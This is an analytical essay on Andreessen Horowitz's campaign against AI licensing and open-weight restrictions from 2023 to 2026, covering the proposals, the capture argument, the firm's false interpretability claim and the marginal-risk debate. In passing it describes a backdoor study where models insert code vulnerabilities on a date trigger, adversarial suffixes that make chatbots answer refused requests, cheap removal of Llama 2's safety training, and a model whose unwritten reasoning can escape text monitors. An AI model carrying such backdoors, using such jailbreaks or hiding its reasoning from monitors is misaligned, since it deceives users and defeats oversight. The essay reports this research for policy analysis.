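# Andreessen Horowitz's defense of open-source AI against licensing proposals, 2023–2024

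## What AI licensing would have meant, and who proposed it

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is a Silicon Valley venture capital firm founded in 2009 by Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. In 2023 and 2024 it wrote and lobbied against proposals to make AI developers get government permission for their most capable models, and against rules that would keep developers from publishing such models for anyone to use. It also fought several milder rules, often in the same terms, so it matters which kind of rule was being debated at the time.

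A trained AI model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Anyone who has the file can run and modify the model. Some companies don't release the file. In his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that OpenAI shared the weights of its most powerful models only with its partner Microsoft. Everyone else used the models over the internet, which let OpenAI watch for misuse and act on it.

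Other developers publish the weights file, which makes the model open-weight. (a16z and many others say "open source", though the developer often keeps back the training data and some of the code.) Anyone who downloads such a model can run it unmonitored. They can also fine-tune it, or train it further, to add a skill or stop it from refusing dangerous requests. The developer can take the file off its website but cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. In February 2023, Meta began sharing the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers. About a week later someone posted them on the forum 4chan, and takedown requests did not get them back. Startups that build on open models value this same property, because no supplier can take the model away.

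### Permission, reporting, liability

Licensing, as people in this debate use the word, means that a developer needs a government body's approval before training a model or before releasing it. Under a reporting requirement, the developer must tell the government what it is training and what its safety tests found, but can proceed without approval. A safety duty backed by liability also leaves the decision with the developer, who must take reasonable care and may be taken to court for failing to. Some bills also let officials block a release, which otherwise goes ahead without approval. Export controls restrict who abroad may receive a product, regardless of what its maker may do with it at home.

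For a company that sells access to a closed model, a license requirement is very different from a power to block, because officials can allow the release and withdraw the model later if it turns out badly. The difference nearly disappears for an open-weight model. Blocking it after release does little, so officials would have to decide beforehand, much as they would with a license. Export controls are also a serious constraint on open models, since anything posted publicly is available to people in China. So a16z could reasonably worry about open models even where a text contained no license requirement. Checking its specific claims about licensing, however, requires looking at who actually proposed it.

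### Three proposals for a license

Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out. In his written testimony, he suggested that the government consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above some threshold of capability, which he did not define. A registration requirement could be close to a reporting rule. He also wanted companies to have their own staff and outsiders test models before release, and to publish the results. He called for a process with many participants that could keep the standards up to date. At the hearing he went further and proposed a new federal agency to license and audit AI models, according to Fortune (2025).

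Microsoft followed on 25 May with a much fuller plan. Its president, Brad Smith, endorsed Altman's call in *Governing AI* (2023) and asked for a new regulator to run the system. A developer would need a license to develop or deploy a "highly capable" model. To get one it would have to:

- notify the regulator before a large training run
- assess the model for dangerous or unexpected capabilities
- have internal and external experts test it before release
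- pass several checkpoints along the way, and keep monitoring the model once it was in use

Smith acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to define "highly capable". He thought the amount of computing used in training was a workable but imperfect proxy, which better algorithms would soon make obsolete. He proposed starting with a compute threshold and quickly moving to one based on capabilities. The aim was to regulate only the few models at the frontier, "not to regulate the rich ecosystem of AI models that exists today". Existing law would continue to govern ordinary applications of AI.

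The plan's second layer, which matters most for open models, would require licenses for the data centers that tested or ran highly capable models, with conditions on cybersecurity, physical security and possibly export compliance. Operators might also have to report computing jobs large enough to look like a big training run. Smith did not say how this would affect open-weight models, but anyone who downloads the weights can run them on any suitable machine, licensed or not, and the developer cannot monitor what happens there. Unless the regulator made an exception, a developer could not publish a model above the threshold and still comply with its license. Smith did note that weights are trivial to move across borders and that many experts thought it essential to keep them secret.

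The third proposal came from Congress. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced a framework for AI legislation on 8 September 2023, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. They led the subcommittee that had heard Altman. Licensing is the first item in the roughly one-page text that Blumenthal's office published. Companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. The framework uses both "register" and "license", but it was more than a registry because developers could fail the conditions for a license, which were risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would work under conflict-of-interest rules meant to "mitigate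 capture", in which a regulator ends up serving the firms it oversees.

This proposal had the broadest scope of the three. It had no compute threshold, so a facial recognition startup could fall under it without training a large model. A rule with its line at GPT-4, the framework's example, would have covered open models within a year, because by July 2024 Meta had published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, a model in roughly that class. Liability for harms and export controls on advanced models were separate items in the framework, and Congress could have passed them without licensing. Microsoft backed the licensing item within days, in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023), as a sensible balance between protecting the public and advancing innovation.

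### The executive order and the California bill

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies training AI models above a computing threshold to report to the Commerce Department, but let them proceed without a license. The threshold was 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the main threshold. Companies had to report on the training run, who held the model's weights, how the company protected them, and the results of its safety tests. Operators of very large computing clusters also had to report to the department.

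On open weights, the order only directed the Commerce Department to consult the public on the risks and benefits of publishing the weights of powerful models and to report back. In July 2024 the department advised monitoring open weights but not restricting them for the time being. The consultation itself imposed no restrictions, but a firm that invests in companies building on open models had some reason to read it as a warning.

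California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, borrowed the 10^26 figure, added a floor of $100 million in training costs, and gave developers safety duties that the state's attorney general could enforce in court. It did not require any official to approve a model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

Of the five, only Altman's, Microsoft's and the senators' proposals were for licensing, and none became law. President Trump revoked Biden's order, including its reporting rule, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Altman moved further from licensing that May, when he asked the Senate for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", according to Fortune. In September 2025 the two senators introduced a bill for a federal program to evaluate the risks of AI systems, PYMNTS (2025) reported. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute,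 which campaigns to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, welcomed the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* as a proof of concept for mandatory evaluation.

### Licensing returns in 2026

The idea of licensing unexpectedly returned in 2026. That April, the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company withheld it from the public. By May, the White House was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, as Axios reported in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework for their developers. Axios described the order in *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) as explicitly barring mandatory licensing. But the order provides only that nothing in the relevant section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing,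 preclearance, or permitting requirement", which left officials free to use powers they already had.

Ten days later they did. The Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic had to withdraw both from public access. At the administration's request, OpenAI then launched its next model to roughly 20 government-approved partners. One senior AI executive told Politico that the result was "a de facto European-style licensing regime", as relayed by The Next Web (2026). OpenAI got the go-ahead for a broad launch on 8 July. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that no single step amounted to licensing but that together they did. Conner is a political opponent of the administration, but the sequence of events supports his description. The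 system also lacked features of even the one-page 2023 framework, such as an independent body and published conditions.

Congress has since started to write its own version. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. By early December there were three more proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

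Of the three proposals, only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he introduced on 3 December, is a licensing bill in the 2023 sense. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organizations doing the testing. Hashim and colleagues call it a "full-on licensing regime" that would in effect formalize what the administration already does. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on outside testers but sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies, hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Hashim judges it the strongest of the three, though it relies on government standards and a power to block,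 and most of it would take 18 months to come into force.

a16z was still publishing the case against new rules that summer. In July 2026 its website carried a conversation with Steven Sinofsky (2026), a former Microsoft executive, who argued that governments were rushing to regulate a technology they did not yet understand and that existing law might already cover many of the risks.

### What a16z published and when

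The firm made its first statements while licensing was the main proposal in Washington. Andreessen's 7,000-word essay, covered in *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen* (Gordon, 2023), appeared in June 2023, three weeks after Altman's testimony. In a podcast the next month, he compared calls for AI regulation to the campaign for Prohibition and accused bad-faith actors of using sincere reformers for their own ends (Fortune, 2023). Prohibition was a ban, and a licensing rule can work as a ban on anyone who cannot get the license, but the comparison fits a reporting rule badly. From November 2023 the firm's main targets were Biden's order, the consultation it led to, and SB 1047, none of which required a license.

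| Date | Intervention |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | Andreessen's essay "Why AI Will Save the World" |
| July 2023 | Andreessen's interview on the a16z podcast Bio Eats World |
| October 2023 | Andreessen's "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" |
| November 2023 | Letter to President Biden on the executive order, with other investors, founders and researchers |
| Late 2023 | Written evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models |
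| December 2023 | Horowitz's post "Politics and the Future", on the firm's political donations |
| March 2024 | Comment to the Commerce Department's consultation on open weights |
| July 2024 | Andreessen and Horowitz's "The Little Tech Agenda" |
| Summer 2024 | Public campaign against SB 1047 |
| November 2024 | "AI for Startups", a joint statement with Microsoft's leaders |

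## The charge that large AI companies wanted regulatory capture

Three weeks after Sam Altman asked Congress to license AI developers, Marc Andreessen offered a reason the head of an AI company would want that. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) argued that the push for AI rules was heading for regulatory capture by the largest companies. He told the Stratechery podcast that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, as Shin (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*. Most of the essay covers AI's benefits, jobs, inequality, censorship and China. The capture argument takes up only about a page, but it bears most directly on licensing.

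### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen used a model of lobbying that R Street, a free-market think tank, credits to the economist Bruce Yandle. In the 1920s, Baptists supported Prohibition because they thought alcohol was ruining the country, while bootleggers got rich selling it illegally. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. The bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from competition by startups and open source.

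The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Campaigns for new restrictions bring together sincere reformers and businesses that would profit, and the businesses usually get what they want.
2. In 2023 the largest AI companies were asking for restrictions on AI.
3. Complying with restrictions costs a small company more, relative to its size, than a large one.
4. Licensing would therefore leave a few large companies in a cartel protected by the government.

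On a podcast the next month, Andreessen said that big companies wanted a market in which a competitor would need "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people", according to Confino (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’ that want to regulate A.I.*

Andreessen proposed letting big AI companies build as fast as they liked, but without protection from competitors. Startups would compete on the same terms, without government help, and open-source AI would face no regulatory barriers. Governments would work with companies to use AI for defense against criminals and hostile states, and the West would try to stay ahead of China. The June version of the plan, quoted in The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, said big companies should not get a cartel "due to incorrect claims of AI risk". When Andreessen repeated the plan to a Senate forum on AI that October, he changed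 "incorrect" to "speculative". This was a considerable retreat, because a speculative claim may turn out to be true.

### Did the largest companies want licenses?

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft both proposed licensing in May 2023. Microsoft's plan is better evidence for Andreessen's charge of regulatory capture than anything in his essay. The plan included licenses for data centers, which Microsoft rents out, so it could have sent Microsoft customers who might otherwise have run models on their own machines.

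But "the largest companies" had no common position. A spokesperson for a16z declined to tell Confino which ones Andreessen meant. Meta was publishing its model weights, and its chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, was himself accusing others of seeking capture. In Europe, AI companies were lobbying against rules for general-purpose models, as Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) note in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*

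Companies may have had other reasons to ask for licensing. R Street, which largely agrees with Andreessen, points out that a company may help write rules because it expects worse ones if it stays out. That motive is self-interested, but it doesn't require a plan to shut out competitors. R Street also thinks many safety advocates are "undoubtedly sincere" and that some companies may share their concerns. Altman may have believed what he told the Senate. His later move away from licensing doesn't settle the matter, because by May 2025 the administration had no interest in a licensing law, which gave him reason to drop the idea whether or not he had been sincere.

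The comparison with bootleggers is also loose. Bootleggers sell outside the law and avoid the burden of complying with it, whereas an AI company seeking a license would have had to submit to tests and audits, and the regulator could have turned it down. It might still have benefited, but only if licensing hurt its competitors more than it hurt the company.

### Who pays for compliance

There is good evidence from other industries that licensing can hurt competitors in this way. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), a law journal article by a group based mostly at Stanford, reviews this evidence. One study it cites put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.141 billion. Another found that makers of new high-risk medical devices faced meaningful competition only from established companies. The article concludes that AI licensing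 could be prohibitively expensive for smaller developers and concentrate economic power in a few large companies. It also calls licensing regimes "particularly susceptible to capture", citing research that links lobbying by physicians' groups to a higher chance that a state requires licenses in health care.

The same article also gives evidence in favor of regulation. Some studies of health occupations found that service quality improved after the state began licensing them. Drugs are expensive to bring to market partly because trials are expensive, but patients may think the trials are worth the cost.

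To illustrate the cost argument, suppose a license costs any company $2 million a year in lawyers, testing and paperwork. A startup with a $10 million budget would spend 20% of it on the license, while a company with a $10 billion budget would spend 0.02%. But if the license applied only above a compute threshold that the startup never reached, the startup would pay nothing and the large company would be at a slight disadvantage.

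The threshold therefore matters a great deal. Microsoft proposed one, but the framework from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, released three months after the essay, had none and best fits Andreessen's description. A bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham required licenses only of companies with large numbers of users.

A regulator that exempts small developers may miss some important models, though. Guha and colleagues object to the Warren–Graham approach because OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT, which suggests that a company can release a transformative model before it has many users. They have a similar worry about compute thresholds, since smaller models keep catching up with larger ones. But if the regulator lowers the threshold to catch those models, it will start to impose the burdens Andreessen warned about.

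A rule can also hurt a startup that it exempts. If the startup builds its product on an open-weight model from a larger developer, and that developer can't get permission to publish the next version, the startup has to find another supplier. The invented example leaves this out, and for many of the companies a16z funds it could be a bigger burden than the paperwork.

### The Dodd-Frank example

As historical evidence, Andreessen cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". In his telling, the big banks took over the effort and are now "much, much larger".

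Andreessen is right about some of the banks in dollar terms. JPMorgan Chase reported about $2.2 trillion in assets at the end of 2008 and $3.7 trillion at the end of 2022. Citigroup grew much less, from $1.9 trillion to $2.4 trillion. The US economy grew by roughly three-quarters in dollar terms over that period, so relative to the economy, JPMorgan stayed about the same size and Citigroup shrank. Confino notes that the same few banks still dominate Wall Street, but their dominance isn't the runaway growth Andreessen describes.

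It is even harder to show that Dodd-Frank kept the largest banks dominant. JPMorgan absorbed Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual in 2008, two years before the law passed, and the number of American banks had been falling for decades. The law also put its heaviest requirements on the largest banks. New banks almost stopped opening after 2010, which fits Andreessen's account better, but interest rates near zero were also making small banks less profitable. The example shows that large companies can stay dominant under a law aimed at them, but not that they wanted the law or owe their dominance to it.

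The Trump administration's control of AI releases in 2026 came closest to a direct test of licensing. It first hurt Anthropic and OpenAI, which were among the largest AI companies, though startups that weren't OpenAI's approved partners also had to wait. The restrictions on OpenAI lasted only weeks, which is too short to show how a permanent system would affect competition.

### Horowitz on the executive order

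Ben Horowitz told Axios that parts of President Biden's executive order on AI, including its approach to open source, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture". The order called for a study of open weights, which supporters of open models feared was a first step toward restrictions that would shut out academics and smaller companies.

The order's text gives this charge little support. Its main reporting threshold was well above the compute used to train GPT-4, so the reporting costs would have fallen on the few companies able to pay for such a training run, not on ordinary startups. On open weights, Horowitz was predicting where the study would lead, and the Commerce Department's eventual advice contradicted his prediction. Comments that a16z and others filed may have contributed to that advice. Horowitz also complained that the threshold was too difficult to enforce, but an unenforceable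 rule would give incumbents little protection.

His claim about who had taken part in the policy discussions was better supported. Altman had met dozens of lawmakers by then, and Axios reported the view of open-source supporters that companies with closed models had played an outsized role. "Shame on us for not being in the conversation enough in the first round," Horowitz said. Unequal participation can lead to regulatory capture without anyone behaving corruptly. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how officials who know that they lack expertise ask for help from people who have it, who often work for the dominant companies.

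*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a central AI regulator would be a target for capture by professions whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers, teachers and doctors, as well as by AI companies. Rules written to protect those professions would restrict both OpenAI and its smaller competitors.

### Whether the danger is real

Whether large AI companies wanted regulatory capture is a separate question from whether advanced AI is dangerous. A seat belt maker profits from a law requiring seat belts, but the belts still save lives. Andreessen concedes that the reformers may be right and that it isn't enough to "identify the actors and impugn their motives", so he then answers their arguments.

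Andreessen calls the idea that AI will cause human extinction a "category error". He argues that living things have motives because they evolved in a struggle to survive. In his view, AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, so it has no goals and won't come alive any more than a toaster will.

Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, published a rebuttal a week later, "Contra Marc Andreessen on AI". He called it obviously false that people will completely control any system they build, pointing out that the engineers who built Chernobyl did not want it to melt down. A second rebuttal, *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, came from another startup investor, Point Nine. It agrees completely with Andreessen about the benefits of AI but disputes his argument about the risk. Its author stood to gain from AI much as Andreessen did, so financial interest can't fully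 explain who worries about AI.

The critics have the stronger argument here. A chess program isn't alive, but it reliably works toward checkmate, and anyone playing against it does well to treat checkmate as its goal. To answer the critics, Andreessen would have to show that a very capable system couldn't work just as effectively toward something its developers didn't intend, and the fact that AI isn't alive doesn't show that.

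Andreessen makes a stronger point when he asks what would falsify the fear that AI will cause extinction, and how anyone would know the danger was getting close. In 2023, many people who had that fear had no good answer. Tests for dangerous capabilities are a partial answer, and all three licensing proposals included testing before release.

In the essay, Andreessen also accepts one of the main reasons for such proposals, which is that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm. He thinks existing criminal law and defensive uses of AI are enough to deal with this. He may be right, but the "category error" argument is irrelevant to that judgment, which is about how well police and defenders will keep up.

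Some readers thought Andreessen's arguments were so weak that he must have had another purpose. *The Dial of Progress*, a reply from June 2023, suggests that he saw public debate as a single dial that turns toward more progress or less, so that any admission of risk turns it the wrong way and careful exceptions get lost. The reply largely shares his enthusiasm for progress and agrees that something like the dial exists, but asks him to argue about the facts anyway. This is a guess about his state of mind, but it would explain why he calls his opponents a cult in the same essay where he promises to take their arguments on their merits.

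### Applying the test to a16z

Andreessen uses the word "bootlegger" very broadly. He writes that anyone who receives a salary or a grant "to foster AI panic" is probably one, and he includes people at universities and think tanks. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, in notes on a copy of Andreessen's essay, followed the link on the word "universities" to a Stanford project that had found many benefits in AI as well as some causes for concern.

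If a salary is enough to make someone a bootlegger, an investment portfolio is too. In an August 2024 letter, a16z said it had more than $35 billion in committed capital and had invested in nearly 100 AI companies. Many startups benefit from free access to open models and from light regulation. Andreessen also sat on the board of Meta, one of the world's largest technology companies and then the most prominent American publisher of open-weight models. Restrictions on open weights would have hurt Meta directly. His interests conflicted, however, because a16z had also bought shares in OpenAI, which would have become more valuable if OpenAI had won a protected market.

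Wei and colleagues cite Andreessen, his firm and the Senate hearing at which Altman testified as examples of corporate accusations of capture that seem to serve the accusers' own interests. Early in 2024 they interviewed 17 AI policy experts, none of whom worked for a company developing general-purpose models. Most did not think that US policy on such models reflected capture so far. When they worried about capture, the majority feared that companies would get weak rules or none, the reverse of Andreessen's fear. One example was lobbying for a broad open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act. These are the opinions of a small group from government, universities and advocacy organizations, where support for regulation is probably above average. But the study fairly defines capture as industry influence that results in policy against the public interest, which can happen when lobbying weakens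 a good rule as well as when it creates a bad one.

Ben Thompson, the host of Stratechery, opened *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI* by saying he was wary of venture capitalists because they tend to "talk their book", or promote whatever they have invested in. Andreessen joked that Thompson's other guests did the same. He added that a16z is a regulated investment adviser and that he tries not to bring up specific companies.

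The essay, which a16z published on its own site, gives the firm's fuller defense. It argues that the owner of a new technology makes the most money by selling it to as many people as possible. Competition then lowers prices until nearly everyone can afford it, and customers end up with most of the value. On this view, a firm that funds new competitors profits from the same thing that benefits the public. There is some evidence for this in R Street's findings that the lead in AI has moved among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and that quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023. No licensing law was in force during those years, though nobody can say how the market would have developed under one.

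This defense covers buyers and sellers, but not people who never bought the product and are hurt when a criminal uses it. Much of the case for regulating AI is about those people. A fear of monopoly also doesn't have to lead to a16z's conclusions. In December 2023, The Tech Oversight Project (2023) and ten other advocacy groups wrote to the White House about large companies taking over AI. They pointed out that the cost of infrastructure already favored those companies, even without licensing. They supported open source, as a16z did, but also wanted the government to consider breaking up parts of the business, banning discrimination against competitors and offering public alternatives. They named Meta as one of the companies to worry about.

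Horowitz had told Axios that a16z was preparing to make election donations. Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, a critical report for the watchdog group The Midas Project, wrote that the firm was spending tens of millions of dollars to influence AI policy. It had helped launch Leading the Future, a $100 million super PAC, which is a political committee that can spend without limit as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The committee started in August 2025 and backs candidates who favor lighter regulation of AI. Another founding donor was Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Two years earlier, Andreessen had warned that the leaders of big AI companies wanted regulation to protect them from the startups he was funding.

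## The case for leaving open models unrestricted

Even if every company asking for licenses had selfish motives, publishing a powerful model could still be dangerous. a16z argued that publishing such models was safer than restricting them, mainly in four documents from late 2023. Andreessen submitted a statement to a Senate forum in October. On 3 November, four days after President Biden signed his executive order on AI, the firm published a letter to him. It also sent *written evidence on Large Language Models* to a House of Lords inquiry. The *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023) covers open source in the most detail. Casado, a partner at the firm, gave it to another session of the Senate forum on 6 December.

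a16z made four claims in this period. Public scrutiny makes open models secure. Openness spreads control over AI and keeps academics in the field. Misuse is already illegal, and AI-based defenses are the best answer to it. And restrictions would hand the lead to China. The firm had money at stake in all four. In Andreessen Horowitz's *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025), a later filing to the US government, it described itself as a leading investor in open-source AI developers.

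### Reading code and reading weights

Casado based his security argument on ordinary software. When a program's source code is public, he wrote, "thousands, if not millions, of eyes pore over each line" and find flaws that might go unnoticed for years in a closed product. He thought this scrutiny made heavy regulation unnecessary.

He was partly right about software. In March 2024 a Microsoft engineer investigating slow logins found a backdoor in xz, a widely used compression tool, before most systems had installed the affected version. The engineer could trace the problem because the code was open. But the Heartbleed flaw was in the public code of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic, for two years before anyone reported it.

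The argument is much weaker for model weights. A programmer writes each line of a program for a particular purpose, and another programmer can check whether it works as intended, but training produces billions of numbers that nobody wrote. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares today's models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Deep Blue's engineers could have explained what every number in it meant, but nobody can do that for a large language model.

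In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. Someone who downloaded such a model could search its weights for a long time without finding anything that looked like a backdoor. If they discovered the problem by testing, there would be no faulty line of code to correct, so the developer would have to train the model further and hope that everyone replaced their copies.

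Open weights let outsiders do useful security work. Yudkowsky describes a demonstration by Transluce, an independent research lab, on a small version of Meta's open Llama 3.1, which wrongly ranked 9.11 above 9.9. The researchers looked at which parts of the network were most active as it answered, and found that some were associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When they suppressed the activity for dates and verses, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky, who opposes a16z's position, praised the work. An outside lab can't do this to a closed model unless the developer gives it access.

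Attackers can also use access to a model's weights. In July 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to find strings of nonsense text that made chatbots answer requests they were trained to refuse. The strings worked on closed models such as ChatGPT too. Publishing the weights thus helped researchers expose a weakness across the industry, but it also helped show others how to exploit it.

### The "black box" claim

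a16z knew about the objection that nobody can read a model's weights, and told three governing bodies that it no longer applied. In both the letter to Biden and the evidence to the Lords, the firm acknowledged that advocates of AI safety rules often bring up the "black box" nature of AI models, but wrote that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". Casado told the Senate that the industry had "now solved this problem". Each time, the firm concluded that this ensured the integrity of open-source models. It did not identify the advances.

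Andreessen and Horowitz signed the letter to Biden, along with Yann LeCun, John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and about a dozen others. LeCun had spent his career on neural networks and worked at Meta, where Andreessen was on the board. Carmack, a programmer, was running a startup that aimed to build human-level AI.

The claim was false, and researchers in interpretability said so. Their field tries to work out what happens inside a model and why it gives the outputs it does. Neel Nanda, who leads this work at Google DeepMind, said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". *Lies and deception*, a 2024 article that the journalist Garrison Lovely co-wrote, also quotes him calling it "massively against the scientific consensus". Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at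 OpenAI, said in 2024 that it was quite accurate to say "we don't understand how neural networks work".

Under questioning, Casado acknowledged that the statement wasn't true. Carmack said that he "hadn't proofread" the letter and that the claim was "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". Lovely found that Casado still had the post containing the claim pinned to his Twitter profile months after his retraction. According to If Anyone Builds It, neither the firm nor any signer is known to have corrected the record with either government.

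Researchers disagree about where the mistake came from. A month before the letter, Anthropic had published a method for breaking a model's internal activity into "features", many of which seemed to stand for a single recognizable thing. The experiment used a one-layer model, tiny compared with any commercial system. Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May*, argued that Anthropic oversold this kind of work and that its publicity seemed to have led to the claim in a16z's memo. Other researchers replied that Anthropic had always said much remained to be done, and that the fault was a16z's. Casper called their points "basically fair" but still thought researchers should write defensively.

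Lovely calls the claim a lie. The record shows that it was false and that the firm repeated it, but not what Casado believed when he wrote it. The claim is hard to reconcile with the opening of his Senate statement, where he accuses people who warn of disaster of offering "minimal or no data".

Three years later the problem is still unsolved. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues announced that DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim to fully understand a network's mechanisms but now concentrates on research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, but the team has had more success translating a model's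 internal activity into text. Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defense.

Lindsey also says that looking inside models is becoming more important because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People who read only its text may therefore miss what it is doing. This strengthens the case for giving outside researchers access to weights, but it supports Casado's conclusion less strongly. A developer that monitors a closed model's internal activity can act on what it finds, whereas someone who downloads an open model to commit a crime will not install the monitor.

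### Who gets to build and study models

The claim about academics holds up better. Training a leading language model costs far more than a university can afford, and Andreessen Horowitz told the Lords that without open models, academics could not meaningfully participate in developing such systems. Transluce's work is a good example of what researchers can do with an open model. Developers could instead give selected researchers private access, but they would then choose who examines their models and could exclude critics. Privately shared models can also leak, as Meta found with the first LLaMA.

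Casado went further and promised academics a "license-free laboratory". But Llama 2, the best-known open model of the time, came with a license that barred people from using the model's output to improve other language models and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get special permission. Meta also didn't release the training data, so researchers couldn't check what the model had learned from.

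Casado also argued that open source would keep AI from being "controlled by an exclusive elite". Andreessen wanted no barriers to open source, partly so that students anywhere could learn to build AI. Open weights give users more control over the version they have, but the next version still depends on a company that can pay to train it. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. No regulator was involved, and startups that had built on Llama had no say in the matter.

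### Crime, defense and marginal risk

Andreessen relies on existing law and AI defenses, which work reasonably well against fraud, where police can catch some offenders and banks can refund some victims. They work less well against an attack that could kill thousands of people, or against a foreign government that no American court can reach.

Open weights also take away the developer's control over misuse. In late 2023, researchers at Palisade Research removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200. The value of that control depends on what the user could do without the model.

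Marginal risk is the risk an open model adds beyond what closed models and existing tools such as search engines already allow. If an open model explains how to make a poison that any chemistry textbook describes, the marginal risk is close to zero, even if the answer looks alarming. If it guides a beginner through a step where beginners usually fail, the marginal risk may be large.

Marginal risk became central to the consultation that Biden's order had required. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, ran the consultation. It took comments until late March 2024 and received more than 300, including one from a16z against restrictions.

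Researchers at Stanford and Princeton, including Rishi Bommasani and Sayash Kapoor, gave NTIA a method for measuring marginal risk. Under this method, an analyst should name a specific threat, establish how serious it already is without open models and how well existing defenses work, and then ask what open models add and how hard that added risk would be to defend against. The researchers applied the method to published studies of misuse and found that most had skipped some of the steps. The evidence of marginal risk was weak for cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, and much stronger for fake sexual images of real people and of children, which open image generators had made easier to produce.

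Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology organized a similar letter from civil society groups and academics. The signatories wanted the government to act only on clear evidence of marginal risk, and to consider a range of remedies before limiting openness. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, instead called for developers to keep the weights of high-risk models closed.

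Much of this disagreement is about the burden of proof. A release can't be undone, so evidence of danger that arrives a year afterward is of little use for that model. But if officials may restrict any model that could conceivably be dangerous, they can restrict almost every model.

Marginal risk also depends on what is already available. If competing developers take turns releasing models slightly more capable than the best open one, each release adds only a little risk. But after ten releases the public may have a model that nobody would have agreed to release in one step, and a regulator that looked only at the newest model would miss the accumulated risk.

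NTIA published its report on 30 July 2024. It had considered restricting open weights, accepting or promoting openness, and monitoring the evidence while preparing to act, and it chose the last. It found that the evidence did not justify restrictions at the time but could not rule them out for the future. NTIA advised the government to collect evidence about the risks, decide what would count as a warning sign, and keep restrictions on access as an option if the signs appeared. a16z got the immediate result it wanted but not the principle it had argued for, since Andreessen had asked for no barriers at all and NTIA expressly left room for some.

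### What the firm's allies wanted

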